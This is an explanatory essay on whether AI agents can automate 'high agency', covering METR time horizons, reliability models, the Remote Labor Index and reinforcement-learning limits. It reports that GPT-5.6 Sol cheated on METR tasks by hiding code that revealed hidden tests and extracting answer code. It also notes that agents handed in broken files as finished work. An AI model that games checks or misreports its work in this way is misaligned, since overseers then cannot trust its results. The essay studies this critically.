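# Whether High Agency in AI Agents Can Be Automated, and What Would Have to Hold

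## What high agency means, and what would count as automating it

High agency is a term from technology culture for the disposition to find a worthwhile goal, start on it unprompted, work around obstacles and see it through. People mostly use it to describe other people, such as founders, job candidates and friends. In the past few years, AI companies have begun to sell agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long sequences of steps on a computer with limited supervision. People now disagree about whether such programs could supply high agency too. Some technologists expect AI to take over the execution and leave the choosing and starting to people. Others think choosing and starting are skills like any other, which AI systems will also acquire.

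Suppose a company that makes nurse-scheduling software tells a new employee to get it used in hospitals. Much of the work is execution, such as compiling a list of hospitals, writing the pitch, filling in security questionnaires, and connecting the software to each hospital's staff records. Some of it is judgment, such as deciding which hospital to approach first, or whether a lukewarm answer from a head of nursing means "no" or "after the budget round". Nobody will know for months whether the employee read that answer correctly. She shows initiative when she reads complaints nobody asked her to read, notices that the hospitals' real problem is the cost of temporary staff, and concludes that the product should address this first. She shows persistence when she keeps going after a purchasing committee twice postpones its decision and her only supporter inside the hospital leaves. At several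 points, the work also stops unless somebody has the authority to offer a discount, sign a contract, or answer for the result if a ward ends up short of nurses.

An AI agent that wrote excellent pitches and completed every questionnaire would automate much of the work here, but little of what made the employee worth hiring.

### The term and its critics

The newsletter essay *High Agency to Wise Agency* traces the current interest in high agency to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality with a following in Silicon Valley, though it presents this as a belief rather than a documented history. On LessWrong, agency means the ability to take the actions you believe would achieve your goals. George Mack, an entrepreneur, popularized the idea in *High Agency In 30 Minutes*. He begins by asking whom you would call if you woke up in a foreign jail cell and could call one person to get you out. That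 person, he says, is the most high-agency person you know. Mack then breaks the trait into clear thinking, a bias to action and disagreeability, and argues that all three are necessary. Without clear thinking, a person acts on the first bad plan; without a bias to action, they never carry the plan out; and without disagreeability, they give up when someone in authority refuses. His main example is Wilbur Wright, who reasoned that because birds fly, flight breaks no law of physics, and so people could fly too.

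Disagreeability is the awkward part of high agency to build into software. Mack quotes the commentator Eric Weinstein, who judges high agency by whether someone who is told no accepts it or looks for a way around the person who refused. Managers may admire this behavior in a salesman, but in a program that holds the company's passwords, it is close to what a security department exists to prevent.

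Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, linked the term to AI early in 2025. *High Agency Matters* (Osmani, 2025) quotes him as saying that agency is "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce" than intelligence, and that he had got this wrong for decades. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, builds on this remark to argue that AI makes intelligence abundant, so drive becomes the scarce input, and that an AI system will not found a business or take up a local problem unless a person prompts it. The research he cites is about people, such as a finding that grit predicted better than IQ which West Point cadets would stay. It may well show that initiative matters, but it cannot show that machines are incapable of it. Osmani's only evidence for that claim is how AI products behaved at the time.

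Karpathy's assessment of those products changed quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he thought agents would need about a decade before they worked, and that he said people should picture an agent as something like an employee or an intern. He also wanted agents to make fewer assumptions and ask when unsure, which means less unprompted action. By February 2026, in a post reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026), Karpathy held that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since, and he credited their "long-term coherence and tenacity". Tenacity is one of the things people mean by high agency, and by his account coding agents acquired it within months. He was speaking only of programming, and he made no comparable claim about choosing goals. Osmani gives people a narrower role in another essay, *The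 Agent-Era Career*, where he says they will choose what to build and judge whether it is good, and AI will do the rest better and faster.

By 2026 the phrase had spread far enough to attract critics. Haigney (2026), in *All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be ‘High Agency’*, recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put "Become high agency" first among the skills to develop for the age of AI. She finds something good in the idea, a resourcefulness close to Emerson's self-reliance, but objects that it is individualistic and treats every system as suspect. She notes that Mack counts Britain's National Health Service and the American Department of Education as low-agency operations. In an interview, *Agency, Agency, Agency*, she added that its promoters attach it to no system of values, and that "Dictators are quite high agency." Futrelle (2026), in *How a New York Times Puff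 Piece Missed the Toxic Creed*, made a similar complaint about an admiring profile of a telehealth marketing start-up that one entrepreneur had put together with AI tools, arguing that the profile overlooked a shaky business model.

Defenders answered that agency is not to blame for the worst people who have it. *Agency is for sociopaths* parodies Haigney's argument as that of a man who stays weak on purpose because he dislikes bodybuilders. *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, concedes more to the critics. It says that people who seem naturally agentic have often just never learned social scripts, and that they tend to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It also says that agency becomes a good thing when conscientious people use it as a toolkit.

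Both criticisms matter for automation. If drive without a sense of what is worth doing is dangerous or useless, then a system that pursues goals tirelessly has only part of high agency, and the definition has to keep the word "worthwhile". The criticism about individualism matters because high-agency people depend on others. Even in Mack's account, Wilbur Wright got his books by writing to libraries across the country, and the brothers learned about Kitty Hawk's winds from Weather Bureau data. The employee selling to hospitals also depends on committees and colleagues who choose to deal with her, and a machine in her place would need their cooperation too.

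### What researchers mean by an agent

Computer science has an older use of the word "agency". *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) distinguishes a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties: autonomy (it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state), social ability (it exchanges messages with other agents or people), reactivity (it perceives its environment and responds in time) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal rather than only responding). The stronger sense adds a description in human terms such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings caution that such a description can be consistent without being useful. For example, one can describe a light switch as an obliging agent that passes current whenever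 it believes we want it to, but this isn't useful because we already understand the mechanism.

In one of their imagined scenes, which is close to a present-day product, a digital assistant sees an email accepting its user's conference paper and, without prompting, looks up travel options and presents the cheapest and most convenient. This shows modest initiative, since the user already had the goal of attending and the assistant filled in a step. An assistant with high agency might have pointed out that the conference was the wrong one, or that the result was worth starting a company around.

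Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, calls a system an agent when its planning keeps improving its ability to plan, in a loop that sustains itself. He compares this loop to fire, which uses heat to make more heat. A planner's most widely useful move is to get data, money or influence that will improve its next plan, because almost any goal is easier to reach from a better position to plan. For example, a person walking towards a door looks for the handle because they need to know where it is to reach for it. On a larger scale, the first hospital to adopt the shift-planning software gives the company a reference customer and a record of what went wrong, which make the second sale easier. Unlike Wooldridge and Jennings's list of properties a system has at a given moment, Kokotajlo's definition depends on whether the system's results accumulate.

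Kokotajlo also compares a human inside an agent's loop to a passenger in a powerful car, whose muscles are useful only for loading and unloading. Once the AI is good enough, he expects the combination to compete only if the human stays out of the way. He presents this as an early version of a theory, with no proof or decisive study behind it, and as a claim about how our world happens to be built. He allows that a system that only imitates successful behaviour can look much like a planner until it meets a situation without good examples. The passenger in his analogy still decides where the car goes, and much of the disagreement about high agency is over whether that decision can also pass to the machine.

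### Whether agency can be measured

Some social scientists would reject any attempt to measure an AI system's agency. The linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and that researchers should study how particular societies mediate it. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, apply her argument to AI. They hold that agency is a status people grant one another, tied to who is held responsible for what, rather than a property of the model. As evidence, they cite a study in which some people came to treat a chatbot as an agent and others, faced with the same kind of system, did not. They also suspect that talk of AI with "increasing agency" suits companies that may later want to blame the software for harm.

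In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton agree that no single scale is enough and propose seven instead: representing the environment and one's own options, directing resources at goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, selecting and starting an action, planning and monitoring oneself over time, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all this without outside control. Each system has a profile across the seven scales, and even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a low one. Chai and Railton write that humans still mostly set the goals for current AI agents, while the agents have freedom over sub-goals and execution. They do not think agency inherently has this limit, since animals and people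 revise their final goals.

The reply answers part of the objection. We can count how often a person had to step in before a contract was signed, or record who first noticed the problem with temporary staff, without settling what agency is. But a total score would mean little, and Timaite and Castelle are right that one component of agency is granted socially. Improving a model doesn't give it the standing to sign for a company, because that depends on what other people and the law will accept.

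### The loop and the harness

A large language model (LLM) alone takes in text and produces text. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, said in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that language models therefore lacked the fast loop between action and perception that people have when they move a hand and immediately see the result. Engineers have since built that loop around the model. Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) gives the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

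The software that runs the loop is called a harness. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are actions the model may request. The model writes a request, such as a search of a database of public tenders. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until a stopping condition ends the run. *What is an agent?*, a newsletter explainer, divides the tools into read tools, which observe the world, and write tools, which change it. An agent for tidying a disk would use a read tool to list the files, a write tool to delete one, and the read tool again to check the result. The harness also holds any memory the agent keeps between steps and limits what the agent can do. For example, a model without a tool for sending email can't send any, however capable it is.

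This sense of "agent" requires much less than high agency. OpenAI's definition, which Willison (2025) recorded as an example of vagueness, is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", and the broadest academic definition includes thermostats. In all ordinary products, the goal comes from outside the loop. Some apparent passivity also comes from the harness rather than the model. An agent that never begins anything unprompted may be running in software that starts only when a user types. An engineer can set a timer to start it every morning and instruct it to look for work that needs doing. That literally answers Osmani's complaint, but it doesn't establish whether the work the agent finds is worth doing.

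### When to call it automated

A workable test is how much human direction each unit of finished work requires. Direction here means the time people spend setting goals, writing instructions, answering the agent's questions, correcting its course, checking its output and redoing what it got wrong. The finished work can be expressed as the hours a skilled person would have needed for the same accepted result:

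human direction ratio = hours of human direction ÷ skilled-human hours of finished work

If the hospital contract represents 1,000 hours of skilled work and people spend 300 hours steering agents towards it, the ratio is 0.3; if they spend 20, it is 0.02. Hours spent steering failed attempts count in the numerator but add nothing to the denominator, so an agent that runs for a week and delivers nothing usable scores badly, however independent it looked. Time spent writing a sixty-page playbook in advance also counts as direction. Even the best employee takes up some of her manager's time, so the target is above zero. By this test, high agency is automated when agents need no more direction than a high-agency person would need to do the same job at the same quality.

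Hours are a crude measure of human direction. A director who says "forget hospitals, sell to care homes" may have made the most valuable decision of the year in five seconds. Any count must therefore record what kind of direction people gave as well as how long it took.

It also has to separate what an agent cannot do from what people do not allow it to do, because the two look the same from outside. Suppose a manager has to approve every email before the agent may send it. If she changes nothing of substance in 200 emails, her approval limits only what the agent is allowed to do, and the company could remove that limit tomorrow by changing a rule. If she rewrites a third of them, the agent lacks judgment, and removing the rule would send bad emails to hospitals. Better models help in the second case. The first requires a change in trust, law or liability, which doesn't happen at the same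 pace as improvements in models.

For high agency to be automated in full, six conditions would have to hold.

1. The agent finishes long work reliably. Researchers track this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
2. It judges well without quick feedback, where only experts or later events can tell a good choice from a bad one.
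3. It finds worthwhile goals unasked. Whether it would need wants of its own to do so is a separate dispute.
4. It holds a goal over weeks without drifting from it, and gets better at the job as it goes, much as the employee does after her third hospital.
5. People trust it with the authority to act: to spend, sign, publish or change systems that others depend on.
6. The work that still falls to humans is too small to limit the whole. An agent could meet most of the other conditions and still spend its days waiting for one person's answer.

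## Carrying a long task through to the end

The best-known evidence on whether agents finish long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures agents by their time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The time the agent itself takes doesn't affect its score.

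### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software work. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, took people a few seconds. One 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Each task came with written instructions, any files the solver needed, and a program that scored the result. METR made sure that somebody had completed every task at least once.

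METR then timed people on the tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each one. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert. The people it timed knew the field but not the particular project.

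Next, the agent attempts each task several times without help, and the scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR's original method fits a logistic curve to these results, one for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and the left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the model's overall capability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are even, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which they are four to one.

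Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the method doesn't force the horizons to rise over time. As of March 2025, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is close to what people mean by persistence. For example, an agent whose program fails a test can look for the cause and try something different, whereas earlier agents often repeated the same step.

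### From fifty minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists models' horizons up to early 2026. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

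By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could say little about the model's upper limit, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR also had few human timings for the long tasks needed to measure the newest models. When METR (2026) released the expanded suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

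METR's old time horizon chart ended with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. On November 20, METR published its replacement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

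At that pace, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they doubled every seven months, as in the 2025 paper. But both figures come from press summaries of a technical post, and "about a work week" leaves out the margin of error, which was already very wide for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Models also did worse than people on tasks in the same update that call for judgment.

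A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and finds it intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. He still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

### How reliable an agent with a long horizon is

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the alarm over METR's result for Claude Mythos, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that few managers would keep an employee who completed half of her assignments. He argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. He points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%.

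Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model in 2025 that connects the two. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its chance of success then falls the way a radioactive sample decays, by half for each additional stretch of length T50:

success = 2^(−t / T50)

With a 50% horizon of four hours, the agent would complete 71% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Setting success to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × T50. For 99% success, the multiplier is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 (about 1/69).

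Under Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. The 99% horizon would have to grow 69-fold to reach a full week, which is about six doublings, or 22 months at the reported pace. If the model were right and the trend continued, Marcus's objection would amount to a delay of about two years.

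The model implies that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon, which we can test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists as covering models up to November 2025. The other rows below use the expanded suite, with values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

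| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 93 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded suite | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2, expanded suite | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded suite | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 | 232 min |

Every ratio is well below 0.32. A single row is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on the expanded suite runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes Ord's prediction. The rows also share many tasks, so one unusual task could distort all of them in the same way. But Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with an earlier set of models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons.

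The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task in equal numbers. On one kind, its chance of success would halve with every hour the task would take a human, and on the other, with every 100 hours. Overall, it would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, close to what METR measured for Opus 4.5. It would also complete 38% of 40-hour tasks, nearly all of them the easier kind. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a single constant failure rate would complete 0.3% of them.

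For a company deciding what to delegate, this is both better and worse than Ord's model suggests. The agent can do some very long tasks if they are the right kind, such as connecting the nurse-scheduling software to a hospital's staff records. It will also fail at some tasks that take a person half an hour, and a task's length is of little use in predicting whether the agent will fail.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. An agent might make most of its fatal mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding the instructions, and be fairly unlikely to fail once it is on the right track. METR's averages aren't enough to distinguish this from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Errors in the human timings would also flatten the curve, because some tasks would appear at the wrong length. The 80% horizon may also be too sensitive to small changes in an agent's ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated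 that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. If a 25-minute task is barely harder than a 5-minute one, a slightly more capable agent can have a much longer 80% horizon within that range, which includes Opus 4.5's original figure of 27 minutes.

Their finding also changes how to read the historical series, because a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40 minutes lie near the two ends of the flat stretch, so much of the progress between them may have been easier than it looks on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth.

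This evidence doesn't yet support a reliable estimate of a 99% horizon. Extending METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 on the expanded suite to 99% gives less than a minute, while Ord's model gives a little over four minutes. We can't tell from a few hundred tasks which estimate is closer. For instance, if even 2% of the tasks had a faulty scoring program, no honest agent would appear to be 99% reliable.

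An agent with an unimpressive horizon can still finish reliably if something catches its mistakes along the way. Suppose the agent with a 40-hour horizon under Ord's model has a week's work that divides into five separate days. It has an 87% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake. If automatic tests catch every failure at the end of the day and the agent can redo that day, it finishes the week's work in an average of 5.7 days. Without the tests, it has a 50% chance of wasting the week. Agents do so much better in programming partly because such tests already exist there. The 5.7-day average depends on each retry being as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the agent failed because it can't do that kind of task, it will probably fail again, and a person will have to step in.

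### When an agent cheats on the task

Every time horizon estimate depends on the runs marked as successes being real successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

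METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends on how it treats these runs. The horizon is about 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The range is wide partly because the suite contains few very long tasks, so changing the outcome of a handful of runs on them can move the whole curve.

If the aim is to know what work an agent can take over, cheated runs should count as failures. A company that asks an agent to connect its software to a hospital's records gains nothing if the agent makes the tests pass without connecting it. The company may be worse off than if the agent had given up, because someone has to discover the problem later and redo the work, and those hours count as human direction. The 11-hour figure might still understate the model's ability, since the model may have been able to complete some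 of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR also thinks that prompt wording and harness design affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be fixable without a better model.

Cheating of this kind resembles the disagreeable side of high agency, because the model found a way around an obstacle, in this case a hidden test. Training that rewards a model for passing automatic tests could plausibly strengthen both honest persistence and cheating, since both lead to a pass. A longer horizon is therefore good evidence of persistence only if the testers look closely at how the model got its results. The testers also depend on the company that made the model. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning for this evaluation, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved METR's published account.

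### Contrived tasks and a small human sample

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing much of his case from METR's own list of limitations. A program scores every task, which rules out work with no agreed answer. None involves other people or agents who act on their own. Few require the solver to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in only a few.

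Selling scheduling software to hospitals has all of these missing features. The purchasing committee acts on its own, there is a budget, and a careless email to a head of nursing could end the sale. Testing whether an agent can complete a security questionnaire would reveal little about whether it could win the contract.

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with human estimates of difficulty, and again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time.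 This is decent evidence that realism lowers an agent's horizon without stopping its growth. However, even the messiest of these tasks was scored automatically, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of work that a software engineer does.

The November 2026 suite adds more open-ended tasks in response to the same criticism. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written skeptically about AI forecasts, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work is needed.

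Witkin's second complaint is that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. METR's 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, but this comes to only a few people per task. In the largest group, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR averages only the successful times, so a task that half of the people fail can look shorter than it should.

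*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's sample were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because doubling every human time doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

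One bias could affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler needed more data from METR to check for it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's. So Witkin is right that the sample makes the exact horizons doubtful, but his objection casts much less doubt on the trend. A factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time.

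The choice of whose working times to use in measuring a model's horizon matters more than sampling error. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own software problems to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models' performance was consistent with their measured horizons only when METR used the contractors' times. A 40-hour horizon might therefore correspond to 2 to 8 hours of work for an employee who already knows the system. Companies mostly give work to people with that knowledge, which is one reason an agent with a week-long horizon can't simply take over an employee's week.

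Data from inside the AI companies fit this reading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks around 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

Marcus adds that the chart covers only software work, and that tasks of a day or two leave out projects an engineer might oversee for months or years. He also thinks much of the recent progress came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its output, rather than from larger models. This may matter a great deal for predicting future progress, but it matters less for whether agents can finish long work today, because a company that delegates a task uses the model and its tools together.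 If the tools make the agent check its work and keep going, the company benefits even if the model wouldn't have done so alone.

### Whole projects, judged by people

The Remote Labor Index comes much closer to the work Witkin has in mind. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released it in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The agent gets the freelancer's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

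At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Project length explains only part of this low rate. About half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than eleven hours, and GPT-5, released two months earlier, had a time horizon of three hours. Under Ord's model, an agent with a three-hour horizon would complete about 8% of eleven-hour projects and a larger share of shorter ones. The rest of the gap probably reflects the kind of work, since many of the projects required an agent to look at a drawing or watch an animation and notice what was wrong with it, which agents of the time did badly.

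In some more basic failures, agents handed in files that wouldn't open or videos that broke off early, and presented them as finished. A freelancer who checked the files before sending them would have noticed, so finishing a project includes checking it as a client would. Agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the 2.5% is best read as a starting point. Updating it is slow because people have to open and judge every deliverable, whereas METR can score a new model's attempts automatically.

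## Judging well when nothing quickly checks the answer

The need for human judges slows the Remote Labor Index, and it is an even bigger obstacle when AI companies train agents. Much of the training consists of scoring a model's attempts at tasks, and a training run needs far more scores than human experts could give. Companies therefore rely heavily on checkable tasks, such as code that must pass tests or math problems with known answers. An employee selling software to hospitals has few tasks like these, since no program can check that evening whether she read a lukewarm reply correctly.

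### How trial and error trains an agent

A company first trains a language model to predict text. It then uses reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. In 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a version called group relative policy optimization, which other developers widely adopted. The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program gives each attempt a score, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training software then works out how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

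advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Finally, the software adjusts the model to make the words and actions in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less likely. It repeats the process over many thousands of tasks.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The model shifts towards whatever it did in the two successes, without anyone showing it a correct solution.

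If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. On average, it needs about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to produce one with a success. A group of eight successes is equally useless, so the best training tasks are ones the model completes some of the time. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups are all successes or all failures.

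The method works very well when answers are easy to score. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way using only rewards from simple rule-based checks. During training, its accuracy on a difficult American high-school math competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### Why month-long tasks teach so little

An agent might complete a one-hour programming task half the time and a month-long task (160 working hours) 1% of the time. If the computing required grows in proportion to the length of the task, each attempt at the month-long task requires 160 times as much. Most groups of attempts at it also contain no success, so the agent learns nothing from them. Producing a group that the agent can learn from therefore takes about 2,000 times as much computing for the month-long task as for the one-hour task.

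Even a useful group gives little information about what the agent should have done differently. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit, which the training software has to spread over a month of actions. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that moving from text prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. Bits are a crude measure, because a verdict concerns exactly what the company wants the agent to do, while most of the information in ordinary text doesn't. But the resources needed for each verdict do rise steeply with the length of the task.

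Sales to hospitals have two further problems that cheaper computing wouldn't solve. However fast the agent works, it has to wait for the purchasing committee to meet and decide. And the company can't compare eight agents by having them all pitch to the same head of nursing, because the first pitch would affect how she responds to the rest. Group comparison needs a task that the trainer can reset before each attempt, which is easy with a folder of code but impossible with a customer.

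We should therefore expect AI systems to improve first on short, checkable tasks, and they did. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and differs from what companies have recently trained on. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up, and that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change. Some of the acceleration may also come from companies prioritizing programming and mathematics, an effect these data can't separate from that of easy checking.

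### Karpathy's criticism

In the October 2025 interview where he said agents would take a decade, Karpathy also called reinforcement learning terrible, though better than what came before it, and likened it to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may make several wrong turns on a long problem and still reach the right answer. The training software then makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy said a person would instead review the solution, work out which parts had helped, and learn from that. He knew of no equivalent in the language models of the time.

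He is right about the noise, but on short tasks much of it averages out. Suppose that half of all attempts include a useless detour. In the group with two successes and six failures, if the detour appears in one success and three failures, its advantages add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so training makes the detour neither more nor less likely. If it happens to appear in both successes and only two of the failures, training makes it more likely. Over thousands of groups these accidents cancel. A company that can afford only a few dozen groups of month-long attempts would be left with many that had not canceled.

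Karpathy's comparison with people also shows how much the hospital employee can learn from a single lost sale. She can work out that the committee liked the product but disliked the contract length, and change only that. A scoring program that returns a 0 doesn't explain what went wrong. The main workarounds are meant to give the agent more of that information, either through a review like hers or from another source.

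### Using another model as the grader

A company can use a second language model to score the work. This grader can run continuously, scores an essay or a sales plan as easily as code, and returns a score within seconds. Training then no longer needs a checkable answer, but the agent learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large grader in place of human opinion and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a small grader while tracking the large grader's score. At first both scores rose. With further optimization, the small grader's score kept rising while the large grader's fell, because the model was exploiting the small grader's errors. When the imitating grader was larger,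 this decline began later.

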